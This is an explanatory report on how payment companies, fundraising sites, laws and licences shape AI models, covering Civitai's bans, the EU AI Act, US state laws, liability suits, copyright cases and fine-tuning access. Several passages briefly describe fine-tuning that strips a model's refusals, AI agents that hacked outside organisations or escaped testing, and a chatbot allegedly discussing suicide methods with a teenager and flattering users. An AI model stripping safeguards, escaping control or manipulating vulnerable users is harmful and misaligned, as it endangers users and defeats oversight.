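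Kickstarter suspended the campaign on 21 December. It collects pledges only when a campaign ends successfully, so the group received none of the pledged money. Kickstarter's chief executive, Everette Taylor, wrote that the company must be "on the side of creative work and the humans behind that work". He said Kickstarter would consider whether a project copied artists or put anyone at risk.

The suspension cost the group its money, but the group kept working. It asked for donations through its own website and later offered a paid image generator. A rule meant to keep such a project off one fundraising site may therefore have led the group to sell a service.

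Kickstarter has since also used its position to demand transparency. From August 2023, it required anyone raising money for an AI tool to explain where the training data would come from and how those sources handled consent. An investor might never ask for this information, and if one did, the public might never see the answer.

Fundraising sites also depend on payment processors. In September 2026 pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists, suspended some of the artists' sexual and violent fiction. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* that the site openly blamed "concerns raised by payment processors", and that even posts several years old were affected. A community raising money for an AI model through such a site would face the same rules, although the dispute was not specifically about AI.

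### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai is a for-profit company that lets people share image models, many of them versions of Stable Diffusion that volunteers have fine-tuned. By late 2023 it had raised $5.1 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz. It earns money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency users spend to make images on the site. It pays some of this income to the people who made the models.

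Civitai's computing supplier, OctoML, was the first to impose rules on it. After press reports of abuse in 2023, OctoML added its own filter to the image generator it ran for Civitai. A Civitai community manager quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* called the filter "very conservative" and warned that it would probably block safe images. OctoML later stopped working with Civitai.

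Payment companies then had a much greater effect. Civitai says they told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual material or lose the ability to take payments. It tried to satisfy them with narrower bans.

| Date | Change to the rules | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Civitai bans incest, self-harm and some fetishes. Content showing real people can no longer earn money. | It still accepts cards. |
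| May 2025 | It bans all models and images of real people. | Its card processor leaves on 22 May. |
| October 2025 | Users can no longer spend free Buzz on sexual images. | Cards return, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual material. |
| April 2026 | Sexual material moves to civitai.red. | That site takes only cryptocurrency. |

Civitai lost card payments despite the April bans described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the processor still considered the site outside its "comfort zone". When users asked why it didn't reverse the changes, Civitai replied that other processors would refuse even to talk to it unless the changes stayed in place.

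The ban on depicting real people came in the same week. It covered innocent pictures as well as sexual ones, and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford plays him. Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" in its *Policy Update* (2025), and said the deadline was that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a newly signed American law against publishing intimate images without consent. The deadline suggests that the payment partners determined the timing, but they may have been reacting to the new laws.

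A site can't easily replace its card processor because other processors face the same pressures. A card payment passes through a processor, a bank and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the bank and the processor have to follow the network's rules. In May, Civitai hoped to accept cards again within a month, but it took almost five months and required a second website.

In the meantime, Civitai relied on gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September (Civitai, 2025). Some buyers may have left because of the bans rather than the inconvenience of paying. Civitai had warned in May that lower sales would reduce payments to the people who made its models.

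In October 2025 Civitai promised that its main site would remain "freedom-first" and that this "won't change", but it seems to have changed within months. According to Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, sexual material moved to civitai.red in April 2026, and that side of the business takes only cryptocurrency. Civitai's change log supports the claim about the move. By November 2026, according to Releasebot, a model could have separate descriptions on the two sites, and Civitai checked for mature content only in the description on civitai.com, which had become the restricted site.

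Grant-makers such as NSF help decide which models exist by paying for particular ones. A card processor contributes no money of its own, but it can make a site either remove some of its content or lose most of its income.

### Copies beyond the reach of payment companies

After Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, users organised to save the models. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People who ran copies at home no longer needed a payment company.

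The ban still had some effect. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes it as a serious setback for people who make sexual images of others without consent. Civitai had offered the models, examples and an image generator in one place, which a beginner would find easier to use than a collection of files elsewhere. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies. These companies can therefore make abuse less convenient, but they are unlikely to stop anyone who is determined and has a suitable computer.

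Payment companies may also weaken one safeguard while strengthening another. Card payments help a site trace abusers, as X argued when it defended Grok's paywall, but gift cards and cryptocurrency often reveal less about the customer. Moving sexual images to a site that takes only cryptocurrency keeps them away from most casual users but could make the remaining users harder to identify.

### Should payment companies decide?

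Payment companies judge their own legal and reputational risk, which can differ greatly from the harm to other people. *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* (404 Media, 2023) found that the payment processor Stripe refused to serve the adult industry, including people selling images of themselves, while it handled payments for sites, including Civitai, that were used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

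The order of Civitai's bans shows a similar mismatch. In April 2025 it banned images of invented characters in diapers, but it only demonetised models of real people and made them harder to find, and didn't ban them until a month later. Although the fetish images may disgust many people, the models of real people could be used to humiliate someone identifiable.

Critics object that private companies should not decide what people may lawfully make. Civitai says its sexual material was legal and moderated, and that the payment companies demanded its complete removal rather than better moderation. A legislature has to debate a ban in public, and people can challenge the resulting law in court, but an artist who loses income because of a payment company's private rules may not know who made the decision. Such rules can also become very broad. According to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform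 Fansly Bans Furries*, the subscription site Fansly effectively banned furry art, which shows animals with human features, because payment companies classed some of it as "simulated bestiality".

Payment companies can reply that they are businesses too, and shouldn't have to handle money from content that might bring them lawsuits or public anger. Their pressure also led Civitai to ban models of real people, which it had long defended despite years of complaints. Civitai acted only when its income was at stake, and the women in those images had no other comparable power over the site.

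The objection is much stronger for drawings of fictional characters than for sexual images of real people, which harm someone outside the transaction and which American law now forbids publishing without consent. But a payment processor that can force a site to remove one kind of image can also force it to remove the other, and its customers have little say in what it bans.

Civitai wants thousands of communities to run their own versions of the site under their own rules, so that no payment company or government can shut them all down. This would protect artists whose lawful work a payment company dislikes, but it would also let some communities bring back the AI models that generate likenesses of real people.

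## How does the law treat paid and free models differently?

Payment companies can put pressure only on projects that take payments. The law also applies to developers that give their models away, though it often requires less of them. Some duties depend on whether a developer earns money and others on whether it publishes the weights, so a model that is free to use is not always regulated more lightly.

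### What open-source models escape under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider (usually the developer) of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations.

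Providers of open-source models escape three of the duties, provided that they meet conditions on licensing and money.

| Duty | Closed or monetised model | Exempt open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
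| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and the economy, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. The second reason is less convincing for safety. The documentation for the authorities must describe how the developer tested the model and what it found, and nobody can learn that from the weights. An exempt developer has to publish the model's capabilities and limitations, but it can leave out the tests behind them.

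Weights also reveal little about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so an exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Even a volunteer group that releases a large enough model for free must respect the rights that websites have reserved under EU copyright law and tell the public what kinds of material it used for training.

The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as presenting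 systemic risk if it is equally capable or influential.

A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest version of the first Apertus, the Swiss public model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations and puts it below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25. This exceeds the threshold, so Meta would have to meet every duty for the model, however open its licence, but it has until August 2027 because it released the model before the rules began.

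This part of the Act applies whether or not a developer charges for its model or publishes the weights, because someone can misuse a powerful model either way.

### When does a free model count as paid?

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights with information on its architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must also not monetise the model, which under the Commission's guidelines includes several ways of earning money besides charging for a copy.

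Under the guidelines, a start-up that gives away its weights and sells optional support contracts keeps the exemption, because the model works equally well for people who buy nothing. It could also sell a premium version or extra tools. It would lose the exemption if users had to buy support to get the model or make it work.

The Act's preamble looks stricter than the European Commission's guidelines. The passage on the Commission's *Recital 103* page counts "the provision of technical support or other services" related to the model as monetisation, without distinguishing optional from compulsory support. The Commission will enforce the more generous reading in its guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A developer that relies on support contracts for income is therefore taking a small legal risk.

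The guidelines count it as monetisation when a company offers its model only through its own website and either charges for access or shows paid adverts. The free version of ChatGPT would fail the exemption's tests on both monetisation and release of the weights. A charity that hosted a closed medical model without fees or adverts would pass the monetisation test but would still have to write the documentation, because it had not published the weights. If a company sells access through an API but also lets anyone download the same model, the exemption can still apply, because the paid service looks like an optional extra.

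Dual licensing, in which academics use the model free and businesses pay, also counts as monetisation. The developer loses the exemption for the whole model, even if nearly all of its users are academics.

The fourth case is a revenue-gated licence, which is free for small users but requires a separate agreement from companies above a stated revenue. The guidelines count payment for "use over a certain scale" as monetisation, and they reject licences that require extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. They don't specifically mention revenue, but a revenue limit works in the same way, so a licence with one would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both have such terms. This may not matter for models that powerful, since systemic risk would end the exemption anyway.

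A few less obvious rules affect community projects. A developer that collects users' personal data in exchange for the model has monetised the model, unless it uses the data only for security. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation. The Commission also lets developers check users' identities and forbid particular dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A licence that forbids such uses would still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software.

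### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the American law firm Orrick, lists eight main changes, none of which alters the open-source exemption. The best-known change delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards. Grok fit that second description in January. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from its prohibitions, so the ban applies whether or not the operator charges for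 the system.

The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also built the underlying model. If a small company builds a chatbot on someone else's open weights, a national authority will usually oversee it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for small providers. It is 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million, but 3% for any company above €500 million. The Commission may well be more lenient with small providers in practice.

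The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

The most prominent investigation concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, two rich developers of closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating them over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Part of the dispute is whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before anyone can buy it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. The Commission's FAQ partly supports this,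 since it counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes this request and an open letter urging the EU to go further, with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. The signatories also noted that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

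### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It classes a frontier developer as large if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model when it deploys it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, and summarise their risk assessments. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the law by failing to report an incident does not face them.

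SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so it covers downloads as well as API access. Its $500 million revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from the model. Meta's advertising revenue puts it far above that threshold, so it would have to comply even for a frontier model it gave away.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, partly by replacing the spending threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties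 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The change helps start-ups funded by investors. A company that spends $2 billion on training and earns $100 million would have fallen under New York's first version, but not the final one. Spending on computing is a better guide to how powerful a developer's model is, but legislators in both states evidently worried about burdening small companies, and revenue better indicates whether a developer can afford a compliance department.

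### Federal tests for closed models only

Under a framework that the White House settled in August 2026, companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, on agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, and that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release.

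As a safety measure this seems backwards, because only a closed developer can correct or withdraw a faulty model after release. But the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and many of the best open models come from China. One source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

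But the framework also leaves out American developers of open models, such as Meta, and they might have wanted the government's goodwill. A Chinese developer's indifference to that goodwill doesn't justify excluding them.

The administration had considered several separate curbs on Chinese models:

- An executive order, discussed in 2025, would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches.
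- The Commerce Department considered putting developers on its Entity List of restricted foreign companies, and also considered restrictions based on supply-chain security.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging use of the models.

The executive order would have put the risk on inference providers and given them a reason to spend more on safeguards than their thin margins normally allow. But a provider can't really guarantee the security of a model that another company trained, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models.

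The Entity List is a weaker tool against open weights than it may seem, because it mainly restricts what Americans may export to a listed company. Z.AI is already on the list, yet CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which maintains the list, could download and test Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

The only one of these options used so far is a non-binding advisory, which the National Security Agency issued in September 2026 with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models, after asking companies including Airbnb and DoorDash how they used them. The committees compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Their recommendations include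 building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and setting lasting rules with allies.

The committees had to recommend all this because American companies were still free to adopt Chinese open-weight models, and many had. As of early December 2026, the federal government therefore asks for voluntary tests of closed models and warns people about some open ones. The administration can still go further, as it did in June when it effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market.

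### Who pays when a free model causes harm?

Regulators usually act whether or not anyone has been injured, whereas liability law lets an injured person claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases it can presume the defect or the causal link.

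The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer publishes a medical model and a company builds it into a paid app, which gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient can claim against the company but not the volunteer. This protects people who share their work for free and gives companies a reason to test the models they download.

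The law is much less clear when a rich company publishes weights. Under the directive, supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial if the supplier uses the data for more than security or compatibility. Meta might argue that Muse Spark Open is a gift to developers, but the company sells access to Muse models and requires large companies to obtain a licence. A court could easily find that this is a commercial activity, and could also doubt that a model released on these terms is open-source. No court has yet decided a case like this.

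A person who substantially modifies a product and supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A business that fine-tunes away a model's refusals and sells the result can therefore become liable as its manufacturer. This places responsibility on whoever made the model dangerous, but it helps only victims who can find out who that was.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Air Canada's misinformed passenger could not have used it. It also doesn't cover defamation or discrimination.

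### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

American families have sued companies that run chatbots for product liability and negligence. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026.

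Character.AI introduced new safety measures soon after the first lawsuit and a separate model for teenagers that December. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a costly step because the service was so popular with young people.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It announced parental controls within about a week of the suit and introduced them at the end of September. It also began work on predicting users' ages.

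The suits probably hastened these safeguards, but the companies were also under other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California passed a law on them in October, and the companies were getting very bad publicity.

Lawsuits can give a company a reason to fix harms that its customers don't complain about, because a court can make it pay damages. A lonely teenager may like a chatbot that always agrees and never ends the conversation, much as some users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Neither the teenager nor an advertiser would ask the company to change it.

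Hosted services are easier to sue than the developers of downloaded models because the host is identifiable and its records can become evidence. The Raines' complaint alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If a teenager had used an altered open-weight model at home, there might have been no company log, and his parents would have had to work out whether they could sue the original developer or the person who altered the model.

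This could discourage companies from monitoring conversations, because monitoring creates evidence of what they knew. Courts can reduce the problem by also treating a failure to monitor as negligent.

### Copyright claims against Anthropic and Stability AI

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the developer of the closed Claude models for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. He then let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners.

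The case was dangerous for Anthropic because it covered about 480,000 eligible books. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts for wilful infringement, so the total could have been between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The payment equals about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

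Getty Images' British case against Stability AI over the open-weight Stable Diffusion ended very differently. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts on its own services. Getty was left arguing that the downloadable model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain.

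The High Court rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy in November 2025. It accepted that an "article" under the law could be intangible, as a model is, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights don't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because early versions sometimes reproduced its watermarks. For some of those versions, the finding covered only use through Stability's own hosted services. Getty later received permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

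These two cases do not show that open developers are safer from copyright claims. They involved different countries and legal questions, and Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If other courts agree, publishing a model's weights could mean distributing the lyrics to everyone who downloads the model, which would make openness riskier.

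Meta is a better comparison for Anthropic. It also trained on pirated books, but it published the weights of its Llama models. In June 2025 another judge in the same court ruled for Meta on training, largely because the authors suing Meta presented too little evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. Neither openness nor the ability to pay decided either case, and Meta did not have to pay for the training even though it is far richer than Anthropic was.

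Money affects who gets sued and who settles. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the month it agreed to settle with authors, so their lawyers knew it could pay. A volunteer group might in theory owe the same damages per book, but few lawyers would spend years suing one.

### Can the law encourage openness?

An exemption also gives developers a reason to open their models. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine when this works. They imagine a developer with a general model and a specialist company that fine-tunes it for a particular field. A regulator first sets a threshold for openness and a penalty for any model below it. The penalty can stand for the cost of the paperwork that an open-source model avoids. Then:

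1. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to divide revenue.
2. The developer chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it.

Their payoffs are:

Developer = (e·w + d·(1 − w))·A − a·w − c·A·(1 − w) − p

Specialist = (1 − d·(1 − w))·A − (A − a)²/w − c·A·w

Here w is openness, a is the model's original performance and A is its performance after the specialist's work. The developer's bargained share of revenue is d, which matters less as the model becomes more open. The value of a good reputation is e, running costs are c, and the penalty, which applies only below the threshold, is p. Improvements cost the specialist less when w is higher.

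Suppose the threshold is 0.5, e is 0.1 and c is 0.01. The figures for the case without a rule come from Qiu and colleagues. The others follow from their formulas if the developer meets the threshold exactly and has bargained for the largest possible share, d = 1.

| Original performance | Rule | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak model) | None | 0.047 | 0.049 |
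| 0.1 | Developer opens to 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| 1 (strong model) | None | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| 1 | Developer opens to 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.526 |

With the weak model, both companies gain, because the specialist more than doubles its performance. They can't easily reach this result on their own, because once the specialist has agreed to d = 1, the developer could keep the model closed and take 0.099, leaving the specialist with nothing. A penalty of about 0.03 removes the developer's incentive to do this.

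Opening the strong model mostly transfers money from the developer to the specialist. The developer can sell this model well without help, so it would comply only if the penalty were at least about 0.88. If regulators set both the threshold and the penalty too high, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, or withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest that rules on openness should change as models improve.

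The EU's exemption saves a developer some documentation and the cost of a representative. That may be a real benefit to a small project, but it is trivial for a company earning billions from a closed model, so the theory predicts that the exemption won't persuade such a company to publish its weights. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold save nothing. Constantin (2026) made this point in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* in September, when Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

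The theory assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. A rule that maximised both companies' payoffs could still lead to the release of a model that helps someone attack a hospital. The EU's decision to end the exemption for the most powerful models makes good sense only when misuse, which the theory leaves out, is considered.

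### Does the law burden whoever can pay?

Some of these rules, but not all, apply to companies with money and not to the people who create the danger, as critics sometimes complain.

| Rule | Does money matter? | Does releasing the weights matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation exemption | Yes, monetisation ends it | Yes, the developer must publish them |
| EU systemic-risk duties | No | No |
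| EU ban on non-consensual intimate images | No | No |
| Stricter duties in California and New York | Yes, revenue above $500 million | No |
| Federal tests before release | No | Yes, they cover only closed models |
| EU product liability exclusion | Yes, the supply must be non-commercial | Yes, the software must be open-source |

The complaint best fits the state laws, as the example of Z.AI shows. The company earned about $105 million in 2025, well below the $500 million threshold. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST has called a Z.AI model the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyberattacks. Even if Z.AI trained that model with more than 10^26 operations, its low earnings would exempt it from California's strictest duties and civil penalties, while a developer earning above the threshold would be subject to both even if its frontier model were safer.

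However, revenue and risk usually go together because training a frontier model costs so much. Some developers can train one without much revenue, either because they have generous investors or state support or because they have found cheaper methods. The EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers the well-funded developers but can miss those using cheaper methods.

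None of these rules works well for people who alter a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The House committees say that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.AI's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $4,000 buys about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the EU's limit, so the person who removed the safeguards would have no obligations to the AI Office.

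Lowering the limit would extend the rules to thousands of hobbyists and small businesses that fine-tune models harmlessly, and the worst offenders would ignore it. Criminal law deals with them more directly. For example, American law now punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, and hacking is a crime whichever model the attacker uses. But the police have to find the attacker first, and a prison sentence doesn't compensate the victim.

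There is also a reasonable argument for placing the legal burden on those who can pay. Economists call people who are too poor to pay damages "judgment-proof", and Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that they take too little care because they won't bear the full cost of an accident. Suing a hobbyist who altered a model may therefore achieve little. A developer with billions of dollars can respond to the threat of a lawsuit by filtering its training data or by testing a copy deliberately made more dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

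That argument works only while the developer can still help prevent misuse. A company that hosts its model can keep improving its filters, and continuing liability gives it a reason to do so. Making an open developer pay for every later misuse would punish it for things it can no longer prevent, and might persuade it to keep its next model closed. It would be more sensible to judge an open developer by the tests it ran before release, but the EU requires those tests only for the most powerful models, and the federal framework doesn't request them for open models.

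## Who may adapt a model, and on what terms?

Most people who alter a model do so for reasons other than removing its safeguards. A travel agency may want its chatbot to give customers the agency's cancellation rules, and a novelist may want a character to always talk in the same way. How much they can change the model depends on whether they have its weights and on the contract or licence that comes with it.

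### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write instructions. The agency tells the model to discuss only travel and to reply in formal French, and its software sends these instructions with every question.

In retrieval, software searches the agency's files for the passages most relevant to a question and includes them in the request, so the model can answer from the current rules. If a rule changes, the agency only has to update the file.

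Fine-tuning changes the weights. The agency might supply 2,000 past questions with good answers, and training on them makes the model more likely to answer the same way. On a closed service, the new weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.

People who have downloaded the weights can train them on any data, for as long as they can pay for the chips. A cheaper technique called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

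| Means | What the user can change | What the developer can see or refuse | Who keeps the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a closed model | Subject, tone and format | It sees every request and can block it | The user keeps the text and can try it on another model |
| Retrieval with a closed model | The facts the model works from | It sees the passages in each request, but not the other files if the user runs the search | The user keeps the documents |
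| Fine-tuning through a service | Style, habits and some skills | It can inspect the training examples and reject them or the finished model | The user keeps the examples, but not the new weights |
| Training downloaded weights | Anything, including built-in safeguards | It sees nothing and can only enforce its licence | The user keeps the weights |

Instructions and retrieval also work with a downloaded model, in which case the developer sees none of the requests.

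Some customers can pay less if they let the developer use their data. Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a much cheaper version, with the same weights, for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. A travel agency that took the discount would give Meta its instructions, the retrieved passages and its passengers' questions.

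### Closed developers and fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027.

Customers can use a tuned model only until OpenAI retires the model underneath it. GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes it at the last opportunity can use the result for only about a week. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer listed only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as open to fine-tuning, and asked whether the money spent on a tuned model had been wasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites GPT-5 as its example of a model customers can fine-tune, but the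 self-serve service did not generally offer GPT-5 for fine-tuning.

The service was fairly cheap. In 2025 OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1. If the travel agency's 2,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each and the model was trained on them three times, the training would have cost $75. The tuned model then cost 50% more to run than the ordinary one.

OpenAI screened the training examples, tested each adapted model in 13 categories of harm, and blocked models that failed too often. It had good reason to check, because in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used its fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

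The usual argument for ending such a service is that newer models follow written instructions well enough for most customers. However, in another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters wrote that instructions and retrieval were not enough to produce a consistent personality. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the cost of checking thousands of private versions and keeping old models running for them.

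Other closed developers still offer fine-tuning through cloud companies. According to the software company Tessl, businesses can tune Google's Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock. When Amazon opened Claude fine-tuning to all customers in 2024, it covered only Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, and customers had to reserve computing capacity to run the tuned model. Customers cannot take the tuned weights elsewhere from either cloud.

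OpenAI's customers could instead tune gpt-oss, which the company released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They would have to arrange their own computing power and accept an older model, but OpenAI could not set a date for them to stop.

### Training on a closed model's answers

A company can also build a specialised model by training it on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to develop competing models in this way. OpenAI does so even though its terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive.

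Developers have a commercial reason to oppose distillation. They may spend billions of dollars on a model, and a rival could acquire some of its abilities for the price of enough API requests. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reports that American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling other companies' models, and that Moonshot denies it.

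Closed developers also give a safety reason for restricting copying. Someone can train a new model on a closed model's useful chemistry answers and leave out its refusals. If they publish the new model's weights, people can use its chemistry skill without the original developer's filters or account monitoring.

This danger is real, but the bans don't closely match it. They depend on whether the new model competes with the old one, whereas a rule meant only for safety would depend on what the new model can do. The bans could stop a university from training a harmless, fully open tutor on Claude's answers. They are also contract terms, so they bind the account holder but not necessarily someone else who finds the answers online.

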